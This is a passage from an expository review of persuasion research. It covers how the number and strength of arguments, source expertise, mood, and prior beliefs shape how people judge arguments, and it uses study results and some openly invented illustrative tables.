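| 8, 2, 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 8, −4, −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experiments with mildly good reasons can distinguish adding from averaging, unlike experiments with the specious reasons in the last row, which every account predicts will hurt. A reader who adds should find the case with strengths of 8, 2 and 2 more persuasive than the single strong reason, while a reader who averages should find it less persuasive. Simple averaging also implies, implausibly, that three excellent reasons are no better than one. Including the reader's starting opinion in the average avoids this, because each good reason then moves the reader further from neutral. An extra reason helps if it is stronger than the opinion the reader has already reached, and hurts if it is weaker.

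Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested the effect of adding arguments of different strengths in four German-language experiments with 118 to 172 people each. Participants read one strong argument for a project, such as an energy-saving heating system for a swimming pool, either alone or after three or four weaker ones, such as removing scratches from the tiles. The table shows participants' average attitudes and their average strength ratings for the weaker arguments, both on five-point scales.

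| Project | Strength of added arguments | Attitude, strong argument alone | Attitude, with added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check, weak additions | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check, moderate additions | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

Added arguments helped when they were rated above the middle of the scale and hurt when they were rated below it. Obermaier and Koch had not predicted this. They intended the added arguments in the first experiment to be weak. After the second experiment gave the opposite result, they concluded that readers had found the first set moderately strong. The health-check experiment then tested that explanation with arguments chosen in advance, which makes the explanation more convincing than a reinterpretation alone.

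Obermaier and Koch describe the results as two patterns, adding for moderate arguments and averaging for weak ones. But the last column of the invented table shows that a single process, averaging with a starting opinion, could produce both. They did not examine participants' thoughts, so we can't tell from their data which description is right. They also always put the strong argument last, and other orders might have different effects.

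The results fit poorly with the simple idea that uninterested people count arguments. Obermaier and Koch chose topics that mattered little to their participants, so extra arguments of any quality should have made the messages more persuasive. Perhaps they didn't because the messages were so short. Readers can easily see that a one-sentence argument about scratched tiles is trivial, but finding the flaws in nine developed arguments takes some effort.

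The smoking study fits none of these accounts well. Its participants also rated each reason's seriousness on a seven-point scale, giving the two strongest an average of 6.61 and the other eight 5.79. If the smokers had averaged all ten, their rating of the severity of smoking's consequences should have been about 5.95, but it was 4.80. A starting opinion would not obviously explain the low rating, because reasons this serious should still move most people towards quitting. Readers may have skimmed the longer list or found it preachy. With only 34 smokers, chance may also have exaggerated the difference.

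### What many arguments suggest about the speaker

Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala proposed that a long list of reasons makes its author seem more knowledgeable but also more biased, and that the two impressions can cancel each other out. In their first experiment, 369 people imagined seeing an Instagram post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. The person who gave nine reasons seemed more expert and more biased. Attitudes to the coffee were slightly better with nine reasons, but people were no more interested in trying it.

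In the second experiment, 374 people read one or ten favourable reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, but made no difference to people's opinion of the restaurant or their interest in going there. The third experiment, with 969 people, tested every number of reviews from one to ten. Two reviews were enough to strengthen both impressions. Most participants (84%) said that people normally leave only one review of a restaurant, and on average they thought 3.32 from the same person would be too many.

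These experiments may overstate how quickly people become suspicious in other settings, because it is stranger for one customer to write ten reviews than for an editorial to make ten points. Catapano expects the acceptable number to be higher in editorials and meetings. The researchers also asked about expertise and bias after asking about attitudes, so some people may have called the reviewer an expert because they already liked the sound of the restaurant. In that case, their impression of the reviewer didn't cause their attitude.

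Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala develop the idea in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), but their second impression is that the source is trying to persuade, not that he is biased. The two impressions again mostly cancelled out. However, using many arguments clearly helped when people cared more about expertise, and clearly hurt when they cared more about not being sold something. The negative effect fits earlier research on warnings of persuasive intent.

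This suspicion can be reasonable. Bayesian models of argument treat reasons as evidence that changes how probable a claim is, so each reason in favour should increase belief, if only slightly. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A fact that is four times as likely to be true of a reliable car as of an unreliable one raises the probability that the car is reliable to 80%. A second, independent fact that is only 1.2 times as likely raises it to about 83%. This calculation assumes that the buyer found the facts herself.

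If the seller chose the arguments, his choice is also evidence. A seller who follows a clean service record with praise for the cup holders may have no stronger arguments left. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and Lai (2026) propose that something similar happens in ordinary conversation. Listeners expect speakers to say only what is informative, and look for an explanation when speakers seem to say more than necessary. Too many reasons may then make a case feel weaker, even if each would have helped on its own.

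### When length is a sign of quality

Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate length with strength because the convincing messages they have met tended to be longer and more detailed. This association may often be accurate, since a person who has studied a subject can usually give more separate reasons than one who hasn't, and needs more words to explain them. In *An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior*, Ta and colleagues studied online debates where users mark the replies that changed their views, and found that longer replies had greater odds of success. Successful replies were also more analytic and less anecdotal, so the longer replies may also have been better reasoned. Because the study was observational, it can't show whether length or reasoning changed people's minds.

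The length of an argument is a rough guide to how many good reasons the writer had if she kept going until she ran out. It indicates almost nothing if she stopped at ten to match a headline, or if several of her points are really the same. For example, a writer who supports electric buses because they use cheaper fuel, cost less per mile and save money compared with diesel may have given one reason three times.

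Length also becomes less informative when writers can easily add words and know that readers reward length. Suppose that 80% of long reports and 50% of short ones reach sound conclusions (invented figures). A reader without time to check the reasoning does well to trust the long ones. If writers then pad poor reports until only half of the long ones are sound, trusting long reports no longer helps. Readers who know the subject may notice that the extra paragraphs add little, but others are less likely to.

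## One variable in several roles: source expertise and mood (1986–2026)

A list of nine arguments can persuade people as evidence, as a cue or not at all, depending on who reads it. Petty and Cacioppo made this a general principle in their third postulate, where they proposed that a variable such as the source's expertise or the reader's mood has no fixed role in persuasion.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a man and a woman riding through mountains, with a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand below the picture. Older smokers who worry about their health might study the reasons, while teenage smokers who want to look tough might find the scenery more informative. For people who don't smoke, either feature can be a cue. An older nonsmoker might briefly like the brand because of the mountains, and a teenage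 nonsmoker might briefly like it because twenty reasons sounds like a lot.

Besides serving as an argument or a cue, a variable can bias people's thoughts in one direction or change how much they think. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, describe a role added to the model later, in which a variable affects how much people trust the thoughts they have already had. They expect a variable to act as a cue when people are thinking very little, and as an argument or a bias when people are thinking hard. They expect it to change the amount of thinking when nothing else in the situation has already made that amount very low or very high.

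### What an expert's name can do

This table shows how an expert source, compared with a non-expert one, should change agreement in each of the four original roles.

| What the expert's name does | Amount of thinking | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a cue | Low | More agreement | More agreement |
| Acts as an argument | High | More agreement | More agreement |
| Tilts thoughts in the expert's favour | High | More agreement | More agreement |
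| Makes people think more | Not yet fixed | More agreement | Less agreement |

Expertise served as a cue in the 1981 exam experiment, where the Carnegie Commission's name mattered more to students who would never take the exam. Expertise is more like an argument when it bears on the thing being judged. A First Look, a textbook website, cites Lee and Koo's argument that people weigh an endorser's credibility through the central route when they care about the product and the endorser's expertise closely matches it. For example, a tennis champion's opinion is better evidence about a racket than about a razor. Expertise can also bias careful readers' thoughts about an ambiguous message, as the *Consumer Reports* name did in the answering-machine experiment.

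A 1983 experiment by Martin Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo showed that a source's expertise could affect how much people thought about a message. Some participants were "field-dependent", meaning they had trouble finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated pattern. For these people, a more credible source increased the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, apparently because they judged the message worth their attention.

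This last role could help explain why older studies disagreed about whether experts persuade. If an expert makes people read more closely and the arguments are poor, the expert may persuade less than a non-expert would. Comparing strong and weak versions of a message would reveal this, but measuring only agreement doesn't distinguish the roles in the first three rows of the table. To tell those apart, researchers also have to vary how much people think and find out what they thought.

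### Mood as a cue, a bias and an argument

In a 1993 study of mood, Petty and colleagues placed an advertisement for a pen in either a funny or a neutral television programme. Some viewers expected to choose a pen as a gift afterwards, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, while others expected to choose coffee. Both groups liked the pen more after the funny programme. Among those expecting a pen, the funny programme also led to more favourable thoughts about the pen, and these accounted statistically for the effect on attitudes. Among those expecting coffee, mood changed attitudes without changing thoughts.

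The same mood therefore had the same effect on attitudes, probably through different processes. The evidence for the processes is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to programmes but did not control what they thought. People who already liked the pen may have found it easier to write positive thoughts about it.

People can also use their mood as evidence about what they are judging. In a 1997 study, Leonard Martin and colleagues put people in a happy or sad mood and had them read a happy or sad story. The sad readers rated the sad story more highly than the happy readers did. A sad story is meant to make its readers sad, so they can treat their sadness as a sign that it succeeded, even though some of that sadness was there before they read it. If sadness had acted as a simple cue, it should have made them like the story less.

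### Good moods and weak arguments

Most research on mood and persuasion concerns how much people think. *Mood and persuasion* (Schwarz, Bless and Bohner, 1990) reviews two experiments by Bless and colleagues whose approach much of this research followed. In the first, 87 women at a German university spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or unpleasant event in their lives, then heard a tape of strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. Some believed the study was about language comprehension, while others were told to attend to the quality of the arguments.

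Afterwards they recommended a fee in German marks. A control group that heard no tape recommended 48.44 marks on average.

| Task and mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, good mood | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
| Language, bad mood | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Arguments, good mood | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |
| Arguments, bad mood | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |

When the task was about language, strong arguments persuaded the women in a bad mood more than weak ones did. Those in a good mood gave almost the same approval ratings after both (4.6 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale) and recommended a higher fee after the weak arguments. When instructed to attend to argument quality, women in a good mood were again persuaded more by strong arguments.

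When asked directly, women in both moods rated the strong arguments at about 6.0 and the weak ones at 3.5, so they could tell them apart. As with the distracted students in Albarracin and Wyer's experiments, recognising that an argument was weak didn't guarantee that its weakness would affect their opinion.

In a second experiment, half of the 75 women had to solve simple sums while they listened. The sums removed the effect of argument quality among women in a bad mood but changed little among those in a good mood. This supports the idea that, when not distracted, only the women in a bad mood thought about the arguments.

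The first experiment was small, though, with only about ten women in each group. Those in the "bad mood" group, who had described an unpleasant event, still rated their mood above the midpoint, averaging 6.1 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), against 7.0 for the others. The instruction also seems to have changed the happier women's opinions without changing their thoughts much. Among those who received it, 19% of thoughts were favourable whether the arguments were strong or weak. If the instruction worked by making them think about the arguments, those shares should have differed.

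### No room to think or no need to

Mackie and Worth explained the same general pattern differently. In their 1989 study, the effect of a good mood disappeared when people could read for as long as they liked, and happy people kept the message on screen longer than people in a neutral mood did. Mackie and Worth concluded that happy people were willing to think about the message but had less capacity to do so. On this account, a good mood brings many pleasant memories and associations to mind, which leaves less capacity for thinking about an unrelated message.

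Schwarz and his colleagues thought happy people saw no need to make the effort. Their feelings-as-information account is based on the idea that people use their feelings as evidence about their situation. In a 1983 study, Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people interviewed on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather. Once people noticed a likely reason for their low mood, they stopped treating the mood as information about their lives.

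In persuasion, a bad mood suggests that something is wrong and needs careful attention. A good mood suggests that all is well, so a happy person needn't think carefully unless she has some other reason to. This explains why an instruction could restore the effect of argument quality. The tape ran at a fixed speed, so the instruction couldn't have given the women more time to listen.

Neither experiment is conclusive. Schwarz and colleagues point out that telling people to take as long as they like may suggest that the experimenter wants a considered answer, so extra time may work as an instruction. But women told to judge the arguments may have spent longer thinking after the tape ended, and nobody timed them. In a study by Innes and Ahrens, happy people distinguished strong from weak arguments after imagining that they had to lead a round-table discussion, but not when they read the message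 as if they had to present an appraisal of it to a class. It isn't obvious why only the discussion task would motivate them.

Later evidence has mostly gone against the capacity account. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of how feelings alter thinking, cites studies suggesting that a good mood may leave capacity unchanged or increase it. It also argues that both good and bad moods can encourage or discourage thought depending on the context, which a simple shortage of capacity wouldn't explain.

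### Mood after the message

In 1991, Bless, Mackie and Schwarz tested whether mood matters while people take in a message or while they form an opinion of it. They put people in a good or bad mood before the message or after it, just before asking for their opinions. When the mood came first, strong arguments had an advantage over weak ones of 0.2 points on a nine-point scale among people in a good mood and 2.2 among those in a bad mood. When the mood came afterwards, the advantage was 3.6 points in a good mood and 1.5 in a bad one.

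A good mood can therefore make argument quality matter more without making people think more. The researchers suggested that happy people relied on an overall impression, such as "those were pretty good arguments", while unhappy people went back over the details, including the less convincing ones. To test this, they ran another experiment in which people either rated the quality of the arguments or counted them, and then watched a comedy clip, a film about wine corks or a report on children with cancer. Among those who saw the comedy, strong arguments did 2.7 points better than weak ones with people who had rated the arguments, but slightly worse with people who had only counted them.

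Researchers usually infer how much people thought from how much better strong arguments persuade them than weak ones. This result is a problem for that method, because a large difference can also come from people who remember an earlier judgment and don't reconsider it. But the result doesn't clearly favour either account of good moods, since remembering a judgment takes less effort and less capacity than reconsidering it.

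There is little evidence that happy people rely more on cues, as one might expect if they don't weigh the arguments. Mackie and Worth found that an expert source had only a slightly larger effect on happy people, and the difference was marginally significant. Bohner and colleagues found the reverse in a study of 64 people who had just received good or bad results on a fake aptitude test. A woman collecting for disabled students gave each person a strong or weak reason to donate and showed them a list of either 2 or 19 previous donors. Among people in a bad mood who heard the weak reason, 25% donated after seeing the short list and 88% after seeing the long one. Neither the reason nor the list had a significant effect on people in a good mood, most of whom donated.

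Schwarz and colleagues suggest that when a message gives people in a bad mood too little information, they look for anything useful, including what others have done. The study had only eight people in each group, so this suggestion needs more support. Much later, *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics* still said that persuasion research lacked evidence that people in a good mood rely more on heuristics. Happy people may instead use their mood as a cue and agree because they feel good.

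### Reading to stay happy

Most of these messages argued for something unwelcome, such as higher fees or extra exams. Duane Wegener and Petty suspected that happy people were avoiding unpleasant reading, not avoiding thought in general. According to their hedonic contingency view, almost anything will improve a very bad mood, so sad people have little reason to be choosy about what they do. Few things will improve a very good mood and many will spoil it, so happy people learn to consider how an activity will make them feel.

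Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995) reported two experiments in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*. In the first, happy people could examine a message more closely than people in a neutral mood if it didn't threaten their good mood. In the second, happy people examined an uplifting message more closely than sad people did, but a depressing message less closely.

Both messages in the second experiment were about students working part-time for their university. The uplifting version presented the work as optional and a way to pay lower tuition fees. In the depressing version, students had to work or pay the higher fees charged to people from other states. The strong and weak arguments were the same in both versions. A cover page also told readers that the essay "makes people feel HAPPY" if they think about it carefully, with SAD replacing HAPPY in the depressing version.

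The feelings-as-information account has trouble explaining why happy people read more closely than others, since it predicts that a good mood makes careful reading seem unnecessary. Schwarz and Clore replied that happy people wouldn't have examined the essay so carefully if the cover page hadn't promised that it would make them feel happy.

In *Mood and Information Processing*, Handley and Lassiter (2002) repeated the experiment with 346 students in Ohio. About half of the students saw no cover page and a neutral title. The table shows how much more persuasive strong arguments were than weak ones, in points on a nine-point scale.

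| Mood and cover page | Uplifting version | Depressing version |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, with cover page | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| Happy, without it | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| Sad, with cover page | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Sad, without it | 1.79 | 0.34 |

Happy students distinguished strong from weak arguments better in the uplifting version even without the cover page, which counts against Schwarz and Clore's reply. But sad students without the cover page showed much the same pattern. Neither the hedonic contingency view nor the claim that sadness makes people careful in general predicts that. Handley and Lassiter suggest that sad people look for something that might cheer them up.

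The study also gives little support to the idea that happy people read uplifting messages more closely than sad people do. In the uplifting version, argument quality made about as much difference for happy people as for sad people. The test of whether mood and the cover page together changed the pattern wasn't significant, so the contrast between sad students with and without the cover page may be due to chance. The clearest result is that argument quality mattered more when the news was good, whichever mood people were in.

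The hedonic contingency view explains why a good mood sometimes increases careful reading, which the older accounts don't. It is less helpful for explaining how happy people handle bad news that matters to them. Handley and Lassiter review research showing that happy people process negative information carefully when it is important or relevant to themselves, so protecting a good mood can't always be their main goal.

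### Anger and perceived strength

Not all unpleasant feelings reliably make people think more carefully. A 2020 meta-analysis of 39 studies compared anger with a neutral state, sadness, happiness and fear, and found no significant effect on depth of processing in any of the four comparisons. One possible reason is that anger suggests something is wrong but also tends to make people feel certain, which gives them less reason to think further. Anger could also have opposite effects in different situations that average out to near zero.

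A 2026 study of 395 students instead measured how strong arguments seemed to them. They rated arguments as stronger when the issue was more relevant to them and when the arguments appealed to positive emotions. Mood had a less direct influence. This is compatible with the German results, where mood made no difference to ratings of argument strength. But the German women's ratings did not correspond to their opinions, so the 2026 ratings provide little evidence about whether mood changes how much arguments persuade.

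### What the model rules out

Because a variable can play so many roles, a researcher could explain almost any result afterwards. They could say that a good mood acted as a cue if it raised agreement, that it reduced thinking if it raised agreement only for weak arguments, or that it was perhaps a bad argument if it lowered agreement. A First Look reports Paul Mongeau and James Stiff's charge that the model can't be adequately tested and falsified, particularly because of how it treats strong and weak arguments.

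The objection is valid against explanations made after the fact, but some results would contradict the model if the amount of thinking is known in advance. When people are barely thinking, only the pleasantness of a feeling should matter. Distracted readers in a sad mood should therefore like a sad story less than distracted readers in a happy mood, the reverse of what Martin and colleagues found. If they liked it more, the model would be wrong about when feelings serve as evidence. It would also count against the model if an endorser irrelevant to a product swayed careful readers more than careless ones without changing their thoughts about the product.

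A real test has to fix several things before anyone sees the attitudes:

- **How much people are thinking.** Researchers can vary this through relevance or distraction, and check it with something other than the attitude results, such as reading time.
- **Whether the variable bears on the merits.** Petty and colleagues checked this before the razor study, but for the shampoo advertisement they considered it only afterwards.
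- **Which arguments are strong.** This requires a pretest with similar people.
- **When the variable appears.** A mood that begins after the message can't change how people read it.

Some of the evidence passes this kind of test. Petty and Briñol cite a 2011 review by Rainer Greifeneder, Bless and Michel Pham that identified a dozen studies that varied how much people thought. Feelings were more likely to have a simple, direct effect on judgments when people thought less, as the model predicts.

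The model's predictions are vaguest for people who are free to think either a little or a lot. It predicts that mood will change how much they think, but not whether they will think more or less. It is therefore compatible with both the 1990 finding that happy people think less and the 1995 finding that they sometimes think more. To predict which would happen, Wegener and Petty had to add a separate theory about what people do to stay in a good mood.

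## Careful reading that favours prior beliefs (1979–2025)

A reader's opinions can bias her thinking for years, far longer than the hour or so that a mood does. Psychologists call careful thought that leans towards one conclusion biased elaboration, and Petty and Cacioppo allow for it in their fifth postulate. A person who thinks harder about an argument may therefore judge it less fairly.

Careful reading can be biased by what a person wants or by what she knows. A landlord who would lose money under rent control has a motive to find fault with arguments for it, even if he has never read about the subject. Chaiken's model includes this motive as defence motivation. A student with no property and no strong feelings may find the same arguments weak because her only course on housing covered the drawbacks of rent control, so objections come to mind first. Both might write down the same five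 objections, but reading more arguments for rent control would probably help the student more than the landlord.

### The death penalty experiment

The best-known study of the problem is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each of these students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One compared murder rates over time, the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

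For each study, students first read a card with the result and reported how their views had changed. They then read about the method, critics' objections to it and the reply to the critics. Finally, they rated the study and again reported any change in their views. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. The table shows the average ratings, as reprinted in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020).

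| Rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

After seeing only the result cards, both groups said their views had shifted towards each finding. The study that found deterrence made supporters 1.3 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points more favourable. After reading the details and criticisms, however, supporters said that either study had made them more favourable, and opponents said that either had made them less favourable. The extra material seems to have given students more to object to. By the end, supporters reported a total shift of 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported a total shift of 1.7 points away from it.

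Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart. Guess and Coppock reject that conclusion, although they got much the same ratings and self-reported changes when they repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. All the students in the 1979 study read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group that read different evidence. They also had to judge for themselves how far their views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's views before and after reading has found the two sides moving apart.

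The 118 people were part of a larger experiment that randomly varied how much evidence participants saw for and against deterrence. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each report in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3, after adjustment for their earlier answers. Opinions of the death penalty itself changed less. People can evidently call a study poor and still shift a little towards its conclusion, so their ratings of evidence don't reliably indicate how much it persuades them.

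### More time on unwelcome arguments

Lord and colleagues suspected that people readily accept evidence that supports their views and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, looked for signs of this extra scrutiny. They reasoned that if people on opposite sides differ only in what they remember, an argument should prompt about as many thoughts whether or not they agree with it. If people deliberately search their memories for ways to undermine arguments they disagree with, they should take longer to read those arguments and have more thoughts about them, most of them objections.

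Edwards and Smith measured the opinions of 54 Michigan students and, at least four weeks later, had them read a one-sentence argument for and another against each of seven positions. One example was that the death penalty should stay because executing a murderer ensures he will never commit another crime. They asked the students to rate only how well the conclusion followed from the reason. On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated unwelcome arguments much lower than welcome ones, often as about half as strong, and took reliably longer to read them. They also listed more objections when asked for their thoughts on an unwelcome conclusion. Some of these objections repeated the same point in different words. Edwards and Smith suggest that people take the number of objections they can produce as a sign that they have refuted the argument.

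The two issues that showed no such effects, random breath tests and death sentences for minors, were among those students said they knew least about. Students who said they knew more about an issue also tended to feel more strongly about it, so either knowledge or feeling could explain the difference. In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith therefore chose 85 students with similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. Opponents and supporters again disagreed about the strength of an argument against it, and the gap tended to be wider among students with strong feelings (p = .07). This weakly suggests that motivation played a part, though the researchers couldn't assign feelings at random.

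Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, used longer and angrier arguments, taken from groups such as the National Rifle Association and edited to similar length and complexity. In two studies, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York, participants rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action from 0 to 100. The researchers told them to put their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students. Participants with strong opinions still rated arguments on their own side higher. Taber and Lodge also report a disconfirmation bias, meaning that people spend more time and effort rebutting arguments against their views than arguments that support them.

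The bias in ratings was clearest among students who felt strongly and among those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge. Taber and Lodge had predicted this, reasoning that knowledgeable people have more facts to argue with. Knowledge, which the elaboration likelihood model treats as helping people examine arguments, seems here to have helped students dismiss them.

In another task, students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each. They tended to pick their own side's arguments. Taber and Lodge found that opinions became more extreme after both tasks. They measured opinions with a six-question scale before and after, instead of asking people how they had changed, which answers one objection to the 1979 study. But they had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any arguments, so the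 other objection still applies.

### Good and bad arguments about politics

Unlike the researchers above, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London set out to compare the effect of a reader's opinion with that of an argument's quality, in a 2025 paper in *Cognition*. Hedrih (2025) describes the paper's three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants said how true they found eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated the quality of an argument about each.

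The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, for instance that America's rate of gun homicide is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In a pretest, 49 people compared the two kinds side by side, to check that the good ones seemed better. Participants in the first experiment also rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The second experiment gave the same result whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

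*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) and *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) report related experiments that give the effect sizes in points on a six-point quality scale. All the arguments were 75 words long, and the "inconsistent" ones contained evidence against their own conclusion in the middle.

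| Experiment | People | Effect of belief | Good against inconsistent | Good against authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 152 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| 2025 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.68 | Not tested |

The belief column compares people who found a claim extremely true with people who found it extremely false, the widest gap the scale allows. The gap in quality depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. In the 2024 experiment, moving from mild disagreement to mild agreement (two steps on the belief scale) would add only about 0.65 points, less than either difference in quality. So belief matters more than quality for people with extreme views reading these particular arguments, but may not for people with mild views.

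Neither experiment found that prior belief changed the effect of argument quality. This does not fit well with the idea that people scrutinise only arguments they dislike. If they accepted congenial arguments without scrutiny, they should have missed the flaws in the weak ones, and quality should have mattered less for arguments on their own side. Instead, people seem to have favoured arguments they agreed with by about the same amount, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

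Congenial arguments might get this bonus because they remind readers of other supporting points they already know, which readers then credit to the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this with a surprise memory test. If readers had filled in extra support, they should have been better at recognising congenial statements they had seen, but also more likely to wrongly "recognise" ones they hadn't. Beliefs did not affect memory in this way for all the arguments, and the researchers suggest that people rely on their beliefs only when remembering is hard.

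### When it is reasonable to trust one's beliefs

A chemist who reads that someone has turned lead into gold on a kitchen stove will doubt the experiment before she doubts chemistry, and few people would call her biased. In 2007, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used a Bayesian model of argument to make the general point that a reader's prior belief should affect how good an argument seems.

Suppose that 70% of studies are sound and report the truth, and the other 30% are flawed and report either result with equal probability. If a reader thinks the chance that the death penalty deters murder is p, and a study reports that it does, then:

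chance that the study is sound = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.15)

new belief in deterrence = 0.85p / (0.7p + 0.15)

| Reader (invented) | Belief before | Chance that the study is sound | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 81% | 98% |
| Doubter | 10% | 32% | 39% |

These readers disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, though they have no wish to protect an opinion. Yet both move towards its conclusion, as people did in Guess and Coppock's randomised comparison. If they then read an equally reliable, independent study with the opposite result, the two studies cancel out and the readers return to 90% and 10%. Low ratings for unwelcome evidence are therefore weak evidence of irrationality. It would be stronger evidence if doubters who saw a study supporting deterrence then believed in it less than similar doubters who hadn't seen the study. Even that could be reasonable if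 they thought the source habitually lied.

The defence works less well for Edwards and Smith's students, who were asked only whether the conclusion followed. An executed murderer will certainly not kill again, and thinking the conclusion false is no reason to think that this fact supports it less. Perhaps the students ignored the instruction and rated the whole case for the conclusion, as people often do in conversation.

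Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment is similarly ambiguous. For each topic, the inconsistent arguments for the left and for the right used almost the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning. The wording can't explain this, but a reader who finds the left's half of the evidence more believable could reasonably think that the mixture supports the left.

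To separate a motive from a belief, researchers need to change one without changing the other. Edwards and Smith describe an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which some people had reason to think they lacked an enzyme and were at greater risk of pancreatic disease. These people were more likely to question the test's accuracy. Few of them can have had long-held opinions about the enzyme, so the result suggests a motive. But most people assume they are healthy, so bad news is surprising as well as unwelcome. A cleaner experiment would lead people to expect both results equally and vary only which one they hoped for. Researchers could also teach people something about an unfamiliar chemical in which they have no stake, then see whether they find fault with a study that contradicts it. If they were as critical as people who do have a stake, a motive would not be needed to explain the bias.

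Political loyalty and prior belief go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The partisan penalty* examines whether people rate the other party's reasons lower even when they share its position, and whether the same reason seems weaker when it comes from the other party. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies with 3,000 people that varied the logic of climate arguments independently of the side they took. In neutral settings, prior beliefs influenced people's judgments more than party loyalty or logic did. Hostile partisan settings did not increase partisan bias, and they made people rely less on their prior beliefs, partly because people rated arguments they agreed with lower. This suggests that people were not mainly defending their party, since attacks on it should then have made them more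 partisan. A short warning about possible fallacies also helped people tell strong arguments from weak ones, which is easier to explain if they had been reading without checking the logic than if they were determined to reach one answer.

### Careful readers who look careless

Researchers usually measure how much people think about a message by comparing how much strong and weak arguments persuade them. Biased elaboration complicates this measure. The table below uses the invented exam proposal again. Agreement is rated from 1 to 11, and people who received no message averaged 6.3.

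| Reader (invented) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and impartial | 8.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Careful and hostile | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Careful and sympathetic | 8.8 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| Hurried | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The hostile readers may have examined every strong argument and found an objection to each, as Petty and Cacioppo's students seem to have done in 1979 when warned that a recording was meant to persuade them. An experimenter who looked only at the last column would miss this possibility and conclude that the hostile and sympathetic readers had hardly thought about the message. Both of the hostile readers' averages are well below 6.3, while the hurried readers' averages are close to it. This difference suggests that the hostile readers did think about the arguments, but dislike of the speaker could also lower both averages without any thought,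 so the experimenter would want reading times and thought lists too. Slow reading and many specific objections would point to biased thinking, and quick reading with few thoughts about the arguments would point to a cue.

Averaging over people who disagree can hide the bias completely. Edwards and Smith's students rated the arguments for the seven positions at a mean strength of 3.53 out of 7, and the arguments against them at 3.57. In a pretest on the same students, both sets would have counted as moderate and evenly matched, even though students with firm views thought one side's argument was far stronger than the other's on most of the issues.

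## One process or two, and what makes an argument strong (1988–2023)

Pretests of argument strength can hide disagreement among readers. More fundamentally, some critics objected that researchers define a strong argument by its effect on readers and then report that effect as a finding. Others questioned the division between arguments and cues that both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model depend on.

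### Cues and arguments as evidence

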